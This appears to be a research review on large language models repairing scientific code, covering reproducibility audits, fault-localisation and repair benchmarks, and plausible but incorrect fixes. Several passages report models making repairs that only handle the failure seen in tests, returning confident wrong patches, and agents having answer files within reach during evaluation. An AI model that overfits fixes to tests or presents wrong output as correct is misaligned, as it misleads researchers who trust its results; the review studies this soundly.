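# Using large language models to debug and repair research code: the evidence on plausible but incorrect fixes

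## Research code, how it breaks, and what counts as a correct fix

Research code is the software scientists write to produce their results, from one-off scripts in R, a programming language for statistics, to simulation packages shared by a whole field. When it breaks, researchers increasingly give it to a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text and code that can read and write both. The model proposes a fix and explains what went wrong. Many of these fixes are correct, but others make the code run again and print a believable number that is wrong. A researcher who only wanted a running script may not check the result.

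### Why research code is hard to check

An error in a script that estimates a drug's effect can go unnoticed because nobody knew the effect before the script ran, whereas people complain if a payroll program pays them the wrong amount. The usual way to catch such errors is to write tests, small programs that run the code on an input with a known answer and check the result. Researchers seldom write them. In *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2022) collected 9,078 R files from 2,109 datasets that researchers had deposited in the Harvard Dataverse, an online archive, between 2010 and 2020. They found that none of the files used the common R testing libraries. They also remark that R users tend to think of their code as a script and often don't write it with reuse in mind.

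According to Dunn, Schultz and Musser (2026), in *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses*, scientists without formal training in software engineering write much of biology's software, and the field has been slow to adopt systematic testing and code review. Often one person wrote the script and nobody else has read it closely.

Research code also tends to come with little explanation of why it was written as it was. Kashiwa, Kurdak and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality*, examined notebooks (documents that mix runnable blocks of code, called cells, with text and output) from 518 code repositories behind papers that *Nature* published in 2024. The median notebook had 224 lines of code and 19 words of explanatory text. In the 19 notebooks whose text they read closely, most of the text was headings or descriptions of what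 the code does, and fewer than a tenth of the text cells discussed the reasoning behind it. This makes the code harder to repair, because that reasoning would tell whoever is fixing it what it was supposed to do. Duplicated code adds to the difficulty, since 42% of the notebooks contained a block of ten or more lines that occurred at least three times, and a repair to one copy can leave the others broken.

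### How often shared code fails to run

An execution error, such as a missing package or a wrong file path, stops the code or produces an error message. With a silent error, the code finishes and returns a wrong result that looks normal. Execution errors are much easier to count, and several teams have counted them by downloading and running shared code.

Trisovic and colleagues ran their R files in a clean environment, a fresh installation without the original author's files and settings. They tried three versions of R and counted a file as a success if it worked in any of them. About 74% of the files failed, excluding those that hit a time limit. In total, 952 files finished, 2,878 stopped with an error and 3,829 ran out of time, so the 74% covers only about half of the collection.

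They then ran the files again after an automatic clean-up, which removed file paths that exist only on the author's computer, made the text encoding uniform and installed missing packages. This time 1,472 files finished and 2,223 failed, a failure rate of 60%. (The abstract gives 56%, which doesn't match these counts.) The clean-up didn't break any file that had worked before.

Later audits did more to get the code running and got similar results. Saju, Holtdirk and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Reproducibility of R Code Supplements on OSF*, took R projects from the Open Science Framework, a site where researchers post study materials. Of the 264 projects they could still retrieve, 261 had no file listing the packages the code needed, so they wrote software that infers the packages from the code and builds a matching environment for each project. Even so, 119 of 460 scripts (25.87%)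 ran to the end, and 175 of the 249 projects they ran had no working script.

Notebooks do no better. Samuel and Mietchen (2023), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, re-ran 10,388 Python notebooks after installing their declared dependencies, and 1,203 (11.6%) finished without an error. Nguyen, Gill and Gulzar (2025), in *Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?*, tested 42,546 notebooks from GitHub repositories that other users had marked as favourites, and 18.5% ran without changes.

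Manual debugging may not get much further than these automatic pipelines. Kashiwa and colleagues spent up to an hour debugging each of their 19 notebooks by hand. Two notebooks reproduced the expected results, two remained undecided and 15 failed. In 11 of those 15, the data files were missing from the repository and the paper gave no link to them, so debugging could not recover the data.

### The common causes

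Most of the failures are dull. The table gives the share of failed scripts or notebooks that fall under the three most familiar causes.

| Cause | Saju and colleagues, R scripts | Samuel and Mietchen, biomedical notebooks | Nguyen and colleagues, popular notebooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package missing or not loadable | 34% | 72% | up to 73% |
| File missing or path wrong | 27% | 14% | 13% |
| Variable or function not defined | 18% | 4% | 1% |

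The R column probably shows fewer missing packages because Saju and colleagues had already installed the ones they could infer. All three columns mostly show the first error in each script, because a script stops at its first fatal error and any later ones go undetected. After Trisovic and colleagues removed the simple errors, most files turned out to have other, more complex ones.

Research code also fails in many less common ways. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) lists what went wrong when Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (a language model that can open files, edit code and run it), tried to re-run real replication packages. Some packages needed Stata, a commercial statistics program that wasn't installed on the machine. Some archives held processed results but no script to produce them. Other scripts relied on features of RStudio, an editor widely used for writing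 R, and failed outside it. In one package, the code omitted the line that loads a popular R library, so R didn't recognise that library's functions. Lakens (2026), in *Automatic computational reproducibility checks with Metacheck*, adds two more mistakes from public repositories: files that somebody renamed after writing the code, and code that uses values which no shared code computes. A repairer can guess which file was renamed by looking in the folder, but has nothing to work from when the code that computes a value is missing.

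Nguyen and colleagues judged that 78.7% of the notebooks that failed could in principle run again with the right files, packages and order of execution, without any change to what the code means. This is encouraging for automatic repair, but it also means that getting code to run is weak evidence of the ability to make harder repairs.

### Code that runs and is wrong

Of the 1,203 biomedical notebooks that ran without errors, 879 gave results identical to the originals and 324 (27%) gave different ones. Some of those differences may be harmless, such as a random number that changes on each run.

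Code that reproduces its published results can still be wrong. Brodeur and 375 co-authors (2026), in *Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research*, re-ran the analyses of 110 articles from leading journals. The abstract of an earlier version, *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*, reports that over 85% of the results were fully computationally reproducible, meaning that the original data and code gave the published numbers again. It also reports coding errors in about 25% of the studies, excluding minor issues such as missing packages and broken paths. Both figures can be true because faulty code gives the same wrong number when it is run again on the same data.

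Many of the problems arise before the statistical analysis. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 64 articles that independent teams tried to reproduce in a project with the journal *Psychological Science*. The teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of the articles when they started from the final dataset, but 28.4% when they started from the raw data. The difference comes from data cleaning, exclusions and the construction of variables, where a small change to the code can alter the result without producing an error message.

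*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026) directly counts silent errors in code written by language models. Agents wrote new programs to retrieve figures from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, a task related to repairing a researcher's broken script but not the same. Among the programs that ran, 46 of 71 (64.8%) gave a wrong answer under the worst of four conditions and 18 of 87 (20.7%) under the best. The typical mistakes were selecting the wrong slice of the data, returning a table of the wrong shape or using the wrong unit, none of which stops a program from running.

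Some classifications of failures now include errors that may not cause a crash. *ReproRepo* (2026), which draws on problems that users reported in the code of conference papers, separates crashes at startup and crashes midway from a "silent wrong setup", where the scripts may run but the released configuration, data or evaluation differs from the paper's.

### Plausible fixes and correct fixes

Take a short Python script that averages five incomes from a survey. The column holds 20, 30, 40, 110 and the word "refused", because the fifth person declined to answer. Python can't turn the word into a number, so the script crashes. There are at least three easy ways to get it going again:

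- Drop the refusal and average the other four: 200 / 4 = 50.
- Count the refusal as 0 and average all five: 200 / 5 = 40.
- Fill in the median of the other four, which is 35, and average all five: 235 / 5 = 47.

Each of these is a plausible fix, meaning that the code runs or passes the available tests after the change, whether or not the change is right. Suppose the authors state in their methods section that they replaced missing incomes with the median of the others. Then only the third is a correct fix, meaning that the code does what the analysis or the science requires, even on cases nobody tested. Typing 35 into the script by hand also gives 47 today, but it isn't a correct fix, because the answer will be wrong as soon as somebody adds a sixth income that changes the median.

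Nothing in the crash indicates 47. The error message is about a word that isn't a number, and all three changes fully resolve that error. The result of 50 doesn't look suspicious, since many analysts would drop missing values without thinking about it. If the survey firm had recorded refusals as 0, the script would have printed 40 without crashing. The same mistake would then have been silent, and nothing would have prompted a repair.

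Repairing a script is a narrower job than designing an analysis, and a person who finds a bad method while doing it should say so and change it openly. A statistician might fairly object that median filling is a poor way to treat refusals, and that 47 is therefore no more "correct" than 50. *Same Data, Divergent Results* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), on a research blog, includes the handling of missing values among the choices that affect results. It summarises a large *Nature* study by Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues, in which independent researchers reanalysed the data of 100 papers and only 34% of the reanalyses landed within a narrow margin of the original effect size. If a repair changes the method without telling anyone, the paper describes one calculation and reports the result of another.

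Telling a correct fix from a merely plausible one requires a test oracle, which is a way to determine the right output, such as a known result, a formula or a trusted second program. For the average of five incomes, the methods section and a pocket calculator are enough. *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier, 2026) deliberately broke working R studies and had models repair them. Because the original outputs were stored, it could count a repair as successful only if its outputs matched them. Most researchers with a broken script have no stored original and rely on weaker checks. For instance, a check that the average lies between the lowest and highest income accepts 40, 47 and 50 alike. A fix that passes such a check without restoring the intended behaviour overfits to the test.

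Nguyen and colleagues give an example of code that runs without producing valid results. One of their notebooks trains a program to classify people using a file of social network data, but the file was missing. They asked Llama-3, an openly available model from Meta, to invent a replacement, and all 24 code cells then ran. They wanted only to make the notebook run, and they state that invented data can't reproduce the original results. But a user who didn't know the file was invented could mistake the notebook's accuracy score for a real result.

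A repair has six stages: reading the script, locating the cause, changing the code, running it, judging the result and explaining what was wrong. In the incomes example, any of the three fixes can pass the first four stages, and only judging the result distinguishes the fix that gives 47 from those that give 40 and 50.

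## How a model reads a script and looks for the cause of an error

### What the model receives and what it does with it

To get help with a broken script, a researcher usually pastes it into a chat window with the error log, the text the program printed when it stopped. In Python the log ends with a traceback, which lists the lines that were running when the program crashed and names the type of error. Some researchers add the paper, a sample of the data or other scripts from the project. A coding agent can open those files itself.

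The model writes its answer one small piece of text at a time, choosing each piece as a likely continuation of everything before it. Its training text included many error messages and discussions of how people fixed them. If the log shows that Python found no module named pandas, the likely continuation is advice to install pandas, and that advice is nearly always right.

A model without tools can't run the script, so if the diagnosis depends on the value a variable held on line 40, the model has to work out that value in text. Reasoning models do this at some length, writing out intermediate steps before they answer, much as a person would trace a program on paper. Coding agents can run the code and print the value, but they still have to decide which value to print by reading the code.

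### Tracing values without running the code

Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, measured how well reasoning models trace programs. They tested DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet on 427 short Python programs from two collections of programming problems, averaging 8 lines in one and 12 in the other. The models had to predict each program's result, without running it, for twelve inputs: five ordinary, five extreme (such as very long strings) and two invalid ones that should cause an error. The models were right between 85% and 98% of the time, depending on the model, the collection and the kind of input. They made roughly twice as many mistakes on the extreme inputs as on the ordinary ones.

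The researchers then read the reasoning behind the wrong answers and sorted the mistakes into nine types. Just under half were calculation errors. The rest included picking the wrong position in a list, misjudging a condition or a loop, skipping statements, misreading the input and mistaking what a built-in function does. Gemini once worked out 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 instead of 8, and the error carried over into later terms of the sequence. Claude listed eleven values for a loop that never runs because it starts at −11 and counts down, away from its end point of 0. Sometimes a model traced every step correctly and then miscopied the final result.

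Since calculation was the main weakness, Abdollahi and colleagues found the step where the model had miscalculated, computed it in Python and gave the model the result. This fixed 58% of the calculation failures. In some of the others, the model didn't use the correct number or made a new mistake in a later step. The researchers also knew which step to correct, which a person with a broken script doesn't.

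All of these programs were much shorter than the median of 224 lines that Kashiwa and colleagues found for notebooks associated with papers in *Nature*. Longer programs do seem to be harder for models to check. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026), a base model asked to judge whether programs satisfied a stated property caught 80.8% of the violations in programs of up to 25 lines and 30.4% in programs of 101 to 200 lines.

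Newer models trace programs better, but the same difficulty returns when a program runs for more steps. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (October 2026) tested models on 400 cases built from 371 Python and C++ programs. Each program came with two inputs, one of which made it run for more steps. In one case, the same loop goes through a string of either 5 or 1,002 characters. The models had to predict the final output for both inputs and, for the input that took more steps, the values of certain variables partway through a loop and just after it.

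GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the test, got 93.0% of the final outputs right on the shorter inputs and 77.0% on the longer ones. The longer inputs also changed which parts of the code ran and what the answers looked like, so the number of steps may not explain the whole drop. The model gave the correct values inside the loop in 65.5% of cases and after the loop in 63.5%. With minimal reasoning, it scored 46.2% on the shorter inputs and about 8% inside the loop.

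One group of cases in the test came from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, and was the closest to scientific software. The best model got 6 of 120 questions about a single NetworkX routine right, and the other models got none right. Other library code may be easier.

Research code also tends to contain the operations that are hardest for a model to work through in text. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), simulating a program helped models write better code, but they remained weak at multiplying large numbers and computing logarithms. When a chat model states what a variable contains on line 150 of an analysis, it is predicting, and printing the variable is a quick way to check.

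### The line that causes an error and the line where it appears

Tracing matters for debugging because a program often crashes some distance from the mistake. Finding the lines that cause an error is called fault localisation. The error log helps, but it only shows where the program stopped.

Suppose a script reads a survey file with Python's basic file reader, which returns every entry as text. Line 6 keeps the rows whose year equals the number 2019. The text "2019" doesn't equal the number 2019 in Python, so line 6 keeps no rows and raises no error. Line 20 divides the total income by the number of rows, which is now zero, so the script crashes there with a division-by-zero error. Line 6 is the cause line and line 20 is the effect line.

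The crash is easy to stop at the line where it occurs. If line 20 returns 0 whenever there are no rows, the script runs and prints an average income of 0. Somebody would probably notice that, but if the script looped over fifty regions and only three had a mistyped code, the same repair would put three zeros in a long table, where they would be easier to miss. To find the real cause, the model has to work backwards from the empty set of rows to the comparison on line 6, keeping track of a value it isn't shown.

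### DSDBench: errors planted in data science code

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Stop at One Error?*, built a test of this skill called DSDBench. Its Python scripts analyse data or draw plots and average 65 lines, which makes them closer to research code than the scripts in most debugging tests. The team took tasks from existing data science collections and prepared a working script for each task, checking the results against known answers or, for plots, by eye.

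They then produced broken versions in two ways. They asked GPT-4o to alter lines that use common data science libraries so that the change would look reasonable but stop the program. They also had Llama-3.1-8B, a small and weaker model, write scripts for the same tasks from scratch and make its own mistakes. A logging tool recorded each run, and the team took the cause line, the effect line and the error message from that record. They discarded every script that ran to the end, so DSDBench contains no silent errors.

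The result was 1,117 broken scripts:

- 385 have one error that shows on the line that causes it.
- 356 have one error that shows on a different line, which Yang and colleagues call a multi-hop error.
- 376 have several errors, from two to nine.

Each model received the task description and the script, without an error log. It had to name the cause line and the effect line exactly and predict the error message. The instructions specified whether to look for one error or more. The table gives the percentage of scripts for which each model named the right lines.

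| Model | Cause line, one error | Effect line, one error | Cause line, several errors | Effect line, several errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.0 | 34.3 | 20.3 | 10.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 23.9 | 11.2 | 2.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.7 | 35.2 | 12.3 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.3 | 34.5 | 15.1 | 6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.2 | 14.2 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 42.5 | 29.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
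| Llama-3.1-405B | 41.7 | 31.3 | 18.6 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.3 | 19.3 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 40.9 | 30.5 | 17.5 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 41.6 | 36.2 | 21.4 | 11.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (sample) | 42.7 | 32.3 | 20.0 | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (sample) | 49.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 25.0 |
| o1-mini (sample) | 43.8 | 36.5 | 35.0 | 22.5 |

The last three are reasoning models, which the team ran on a random sample of 96 scripts with one error and 40 with several. Their advantage was small on the scripts with one error and larger on those with several. On the same sample, DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length, found the cause lines in 12.5% of the scripts with several errors.

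Nearly every model was better at finding the cause line than the effect line. For multi-hop errors, three models examined more closely found the cause about as often as for other errors, but were much worse at predicting where the script would crash. This fits the results on tracing, since a suspicious line can stand out because it looks unlike correct code, whereas predicting the crash requires following the values through the script.

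Accuracy also depended heavily on the kind of error. When the error was an undefined name, 64% to 85% of the cause lines that the same three models named were correct, compared with 0% to 13% when a file was missing. The models couldn't see the folder, so they had no way to know which files existed. Missing files and wrong paths were among the most common faults in the audits of shared research code, and the solution is to show the model the folder. The team also compared scripts using five libraries, and those using pandas, the main Python library for tables of data, were the hardest.

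Real debugging is easier than DSDBench in that a researcher normally has the error log, and with it the effect line, but harder in that nobody tells the researcher how many errors there are. The scores date from March 2025, and the models tested are several generations old. Today's models would probably do much better, but nobody seems to have published results for newer models on DSDBench.

Two other tests give some idea of what has changed, although both measure repairs. *MLDebugging* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) asked models of about the same age as those in the table to fix Python code that combines several libraries. The best, DeepSeek-V3, fixed 58.7% of the programs, but 23.8% of those where the error came from misunderstanding what the task required. That kind of error may leave no single line looking wrong. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) compares the lines that newer models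 changed with the lines that needed changing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 85.7% of the necessary changes, and 78.1% of its changes were necessary. Models also altered more correct code when a program had more bugs. Unneeded changes are a particular problem in an analysis script because each one might shift a result.

### Wrong repairs often start from the wrong cause

DSDBench scores only the diagnosis. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, studied what goes wrong in the repairs. They gave 832 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real faults in Java projects, to GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The experiments began in November 2025, and the models had no tools. The bugs come from ordinary software, so the percentages may not carry over to research code.

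The models' task was easier because they received exactly the functions that the original developers had changed to fix each bug. Given only those functions, they produced repairs that passed the developers' tests for 21.0% to 26.3% of the bugs. This rose to as much as 55.9% when they also saw the tests that exposed the bug and had to predict which lines would run.

To find out why repairs failed, two of the researchers independently examined a sample of 812 repairs and compared each one with the developers' own fix. They judged 590 (72.7%) to be faulty. The sample includes several repairs of the same bug, so 72.7% isn't the share of bugs that the models failed to fix. The table shows the number of faulty repairs of each type.

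| What was wrong with the repair | Repairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It changed code that wasn't the cause of the bug | 271 | 45.9% |
| It changed the relevant code in the wrong way | 109 | 18.5% |
| It used a name that doesn't exist in the project | 65 | 11.0% |
| It fixed only some of the places that needed fixing | 52 | 8.8% |
| It set a condition too broadly or too narrowly | 20 | 3.4% |
| It misused an existing function | 15 | 2.5% |
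| It added conditions that nobody needed | 14 | 2.4% |
| It broke the syntax or structure of the code | 14 | 2.4% |
| It handled only the failure seen in the tests | 12 | 2.0% |
| It left out an import or dependency | 11 | 1.9% |
| Other | 7 | 1.2% |

Mistaken causes were the largest group for all three models, even though the search had already been narrowed to a few functions. Finding the fault in a 500-line script is harder when the user has no idea which part is broken. The researchers used the developers' fix as the standard, and a different repair might also work. This could move some cases out of the second row, but it is less of a problem for the first row, which covers changes that leave the fault in place.

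Incomplete information explains some of the other mistakes. In one bug, the developers' fix used a new variable called removeGlobals. A model's repair used removeGlobal, which doesn't exist in the project, so the program no longer compiled. A mistake like that is harmless because the researcher finds out immediately.

Repairs that only handle the failure in the tests are harder to notice. One of these bugs, Chart-17, was in code that copies a time series, a list of values recorded over time. The code copied everything from item 0 to the last item, whose number is the length of the series minus one. For an empty series that number is −1, so the copy failed. Claude's repair handled empty series separately and kept the old copying method for all others. The developers had replaced that method entirely, with one that duplicates the whole object and the list of data inside it. Claude's version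 passed all the tests because they didn't check the difference. Like the repair that returns 0 when there are no rows, it stops one input from crashing the program without dealing with why it crashed.

Cai and colleagues also tested whether the models understood how the buggy programs ran. The models identified exactly which existing tests exposed a bug for between 23.0% and 40.9% of the bugs. They were better at predicting which lines would run, and 39 of the 44 worst predictions involved a branch, a point where the program chooses between two paths. Models that did well on these questions for a given bug were more likely to repair it, but some repairs passed the tests even though the model had wrongly described how the program ran. A passing repair is therefore weak evidence that the model's explanation is right.

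### Reading a whole repository without running it

The studies so far gave models a function or a script. *ReproRepo*, from June 2026, tests coding agents on entire projects. It covers 1,149 machine learning papers from three conferences held between 2022 and 2026, and the code their authors released on GitHub. Users of that code had reported 7,553 problems that got in the way of reproducing the results. The researchers hid these reports from two agents, Claude Code and Codex, and had them predict the problems from the paper and the code. The agents could open every file but had no internet access and were told not to run anything.

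Each agent produced a ranked list of problems, and only the first ten counted. Another language model then compared the list with the users' reports. It classified a prediction as exact if the prediction described essentially the same problem with the same trigger, and as related if the prediction overlapped with the report without matching it. The table shows the results for the 280 papers from 2026.

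| Model | Reported problems predicted exactly | Predicted exactly or related | Papers with at least one exact prediction | Papers with at least one exact or related prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.4% | 58.1% | 59.7% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.7% | 54.1% | 52.0% | 86.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.3% | 53.1% | 47.6% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 13.4% | 43.4% | 33.0% | 82.1% |

The headline figure of 89.7% in the last column counts related predictions, which can be far from a diagnosis. In one example, a user couldn't load a released model to try it on new images, and the agent had predicted that the project lacked instructions for training that model. The comparison counted the two as related, but the prediction wouldn't have helped the user. The 25.4% is a better guide to how often an agent finds the actual fault by reading. When a person re-checked 100 of the matches,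 16 turned out not to be matches, so even these figures are probably a little high.

The agents were best at finding problems that can be seen by reading the files. In one exact prediction, the project's instructions gave a command for testing on real data, but the script it called didn't accept the options in that command. The agents were also good at finding incorrect setups that raise no error and, to a lesser extent, crashes at startup. Having the paper as well as the code raised the share of exact predictions from 20.9% to 25.4%, since some of these faults are visible only when the code is compared with the paper.

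They missed more of the crashes that happen midway through a run and more of the cases where the code finishes but its numbers disagree with the paper's. Finding either kind of error usually requires running the code. Users may also fail to notice wrong numbers and so never report them, which would make the real gap wider than it appears from the reports.

The agents rarely raised false alarms. When a project's authors had already fixed a reported problem, the agents still predicted it in at most 3.5% of papers. The researchers also examined 89 single-report papers where the agent's top prediction didn't match the report. In all 89, the agent pointed to concrete evidence in the files, such as a missing dependency or instructions that contradicted the code. An agent that reads a project before anyone runs it can therefore produce a useful list of things to check, at an average cost of $1.26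 per paper with GPT-5.5.

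## How repair loops work and how often they restore the original results

An agent that only reads a project can't tell whether its changes work. Most repair tools therefore run the code, show the model what went wrong and ask for another change, a cycle called a repair loop. In prompt-based repair, something outside the model runs the script, while a coding agent runs it itself.

### Prompt-based repair and coding agents

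In prompt-based repair, a person or a small program runs the broken script, saves the error log, and sends both to the model with a request for a fix. The model returns a new version of the script, which the person or program saves over the old one and runs. If it crashes, the new log goes back to the model, and this repeats until the script runs to the end or the loop reaches its limit on rounds. A researcher who pastes an error message into a chat window and copies the answer back is doing the same thing by hand.

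In a coding agent, a program runs the commands that the model writes and returns their output to the model. The agent can list a folder, look at the first rows of a data file, run half of a script, change one line and run everything again. It also decides when it has finished.

Suppose an R script loads a package that isn't installed and then reads survey.csv from a folder that exists only on the author's laptop. In prompt-based repair, the first log shows the missing package, and the model adds a line to install it. The second log shows the missing file. The model can't list the available files, so it has to guess a path and may use up its remaining rounds guessing. An agent can list the files. It finds survey_raw.csv and survey_clean.csv, picks one, and the script runs. Either file clears the error, but only one gives the published result, and no error message remains to show whether the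 agent picked the right one.

### Five R studies broken in 130 ways

Shah and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same kind of broken scripts. They searched an existing collection of R code for social science papers whose text, code and data were all open and whose code still produced the published results. Five papers qualified. The team then damaged copies of the working code, using the faults that audits of shared research code had found most often. This gave 130 broken versions, each with its data, its helper scripts and the text of the paper. Most versions contain several faults, and the team sorted them into three categories:

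- **Category A:** faults that stop the script but leave the analysis alone, such as a wrong file path, a missing package or a typo.
- **Category B:** faults that take some reasoning about the code, such as an outdated package, several syntax errors or a few missing lines, on top of at least one category A fault.
- **Category C:** missing analytical logic, such as a deleted function or an incomplete block of code, mixed with faults from A and B and sometimes spread over several files.

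One of the deleted functions is called linterp. The original version starts by fitting a straight line to the data and taking the slope. The broken version contains only a command that stops the script with the message "Not implemented". The name suggests linear interpolation, which estimates a value between two known points by drawing a line between them. A model with only the name to go on might write a textbook interpolation function, and the script would then run but perform a different calculation from the original.

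For prompt-based repair, the team used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's openly available Qwen3-Coder. Each model got each broken version with three prompts. The minimal prompt contained the script and the error log, the medium prompt added the text of the paper, and the full prompt added the other scripts and more detailed instructions. Every run had up to five rounds, each in a fresh container, an isolated software environment that starts out identical each time. With 130 versions, three models and three prompts, there were 1,170 runs.

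For the agents, the team used only Qwen3-Coder, running it in two agent programs, OpenCode and Anthropic's Claude Code. The team told the agents to run the script, find the source of the failure, make the smallest change that fixes it and run the script again, for up to 20 minutes.

A repair counted as a success only if its outputs matched the stored outputs of the undamaged code. This standard is much stricter than the one used in many tests of code repair, which is the main reason to take the results seriously.

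### How many results came back

Prompt-based repair restored the original results in 31% to 79% of cases, depending on the model, the prompt and the category. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. With only the script and the log, it restored 71.9% of the versions in category A, 78.7% in B and 59.2% in C. GPT-4o needed more information in the prompt, and its success rate in category C rose from 42.9% with the minimal prompt to 71.4% with the full one, close to Gemini's 73.5%. Qwen3-Coder restored 52.9% of category A with every prompt, 46.8% to 55.3% of category B and 32.7% to 54.2% of category C.

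Context helped most in category C, where a model can only recover a deleted calculation from the paper or the other scripts. But Gemini's scores on some easier faults fell when the team added the paper. The full prompt added both the other scripts and more detailed instructions, so it is unclear which produced the gain. A paper also contains the published numbers, so a model that reads it can try to match them.

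With the same Qwen3-Coder model, the agents did much better. The table gives the share of versions restored.

| Category | Prompt-based, full prompt | OpenCode agent | Claude Code agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: execution faults | 52.9% | 81.5% | 96.3% |
| B: code-level faults | 55.3% | 76.9% | 91.7% |
| C: missing logic | 54.2% | 69.2% | 82.1% |

The agents gained most on the easiest faults. Claude Code scored 43.4 points higher than the prompt-based loop in category A and 27.9 points higher in category C. The likely reason, as in the survey.csv example, is that an agent can look at the files in the project folder. Giving Qwen3-Coder the paper didn't change its category A score, presumably because a paper doesn't list those files. Looking through the folder helps less in category C, where the missing code isn't anywhere in the project.

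Claude Code also beat OpenCode by 13 to 15 points in every category, although both used the same model. The program around the model controls how the model reads files and makes edits, and here it mattered about as much as a change of model might. A score for Qwen3-Coder therefore means little without knowing which program it ran in.

### Weak points of the comparison

The 130 cases come from only five studies. Versions of the same study share data, packages and outputs, so if one output is hard to match exactly, every version of that study will tend to fail. That might be why Qwen3-Coder with the full prompt scored about the same in all three categories. The code from the five studies was also unusually tidy, since it had to work perfectly before anyone broke it. In the audits of real repositories, debugging often stopped because data were missing, but every version in this benchmark includes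 its data. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably score higher.

The number of agent runs is uncertain too. Most of the prompt-based percentages fit 34 versions in category A, 47 in B and 49 in C, which add up to 130, but the agents' percentages don't fit those totals. With at most 34 versions, 96.3% can only be 26 out of 27, so the agents probably ran on fewer versions, or some runs weren't counted. If the seven missing versions in category A were all failures, Claude Code would have restored 76% and OpenCode 65%, still better than the prompt-based loop's 53%. In category C, the agents' figures fit at most 39 of the 49 versions, and counting the other ten as failures would put OpenCode at 55%, level with the prompt-based loop.

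The correct outputs were also in the agents' container, in a folder next to the work. The agents were instructed not to open it until the repaired script ran, and then to compare the results and write a one-word verdict. Shah and colleagues checked the logs and found that no agent had opened the folder before completing its repair. That is reassuring, though keeping the folder out of the agents' reach during the repair would have ruled out early access entirely.

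For the question of plausible but incorrect fixes, the bigger gap is in how the team recorded failures. They labelled each run "Reproduced" or "Not Reproduced", and the second label covers both scripts that still crash and scripts that run but print wrong numbers. Only the latter could mislead a researcher. Claude Code failed on about 18% of category C, but the published figures don't show how many of those scripts ran. Shah and colleagues still plan to analyse the cases where a script runs but prints wrong numbers.

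The prompt-based loop is likely to leave wrong results uncorrected. All three prompts call for a script that "runs successfully", and the agents' instructions describe the job as making the code run. The prompt-based loop stops once a script runs, even if its numbers are wrong and rounds remain. The script's outputs are compared with the stored ones only after the loop, so the model gets no feedback on the errors.

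In their introduction, Shah and colleagues write that models often make plausible but incorrect suggestions, miss analytical logic and ignore domain assumptions. They cite two works for this. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reviews research on generated text that is false or doesn't follow from its source. Its examples include a model crediting Thomas Edison with the telephone and a model solving 2x + 3 = 11 as x = 3. The other work tested whether language models can serve as a store of biomedical knowledge. GPT-4 gave a factual definition for 70% of the chemical compounds and factual relations between compounds and fungi in 43.6% of cases. Both works show that models produce convincing falsehoods, and it would be surprising if code were exempt. But neither work tested code repair, and Shah and colleagues' own experiment doesn't show how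 often such errors occur when a model repairs an analysis script.

### Loops that can see a wrong answer, and loops that end with one

Results differ when the loop can detect wrong output. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models short Python problems with tests. When a solution crashed or failed a test, the model received its own code and the error, and tried again for up to four more rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Shah and colleagues also used, solved 66.5% of one set of 257 basic problems on its first attempt, 85.2% after one repair, 89.1% after two and 92.2% after four. The other models showed the same pattern, with 76% to 95% of the total gain coming in the first two repair rounds.

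The models repaired about 77% of the errors caused by an undefined name, but about 45% of the cases where the code ran and gave the wrong answer. So wrong answers are the hardest errors to repair even when a test exposes them, and in the prompt-based loop for the R studies nothing exposed them. These repair rates come from exercises of a few lines with tests supplied, though, and most analysis scripts are longer and have no tests.

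*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) comes closer to separately counting the cases that the R benchmark merged. It tested four models as agents on ordinary software repair, using 50 real bug reports from five large Python projects, including the astronomy library Astropy and the machine learning library scikit-learn. Each model tried each task five times. Mehta recorded how often a run ended with a patch, meaning a finished set of changes, and how often that patch passed the project's tests.

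| Model | Runs that ended with a patch | Runs whose patch passed the tests | Tasks with five patches, none passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 |

GPT-5 always finished and was wrong more than half the time. Gemini finished least often, but when it couldn't fix a bug it was more likely to submit nothing, so the user would at least know that the bug was still there.

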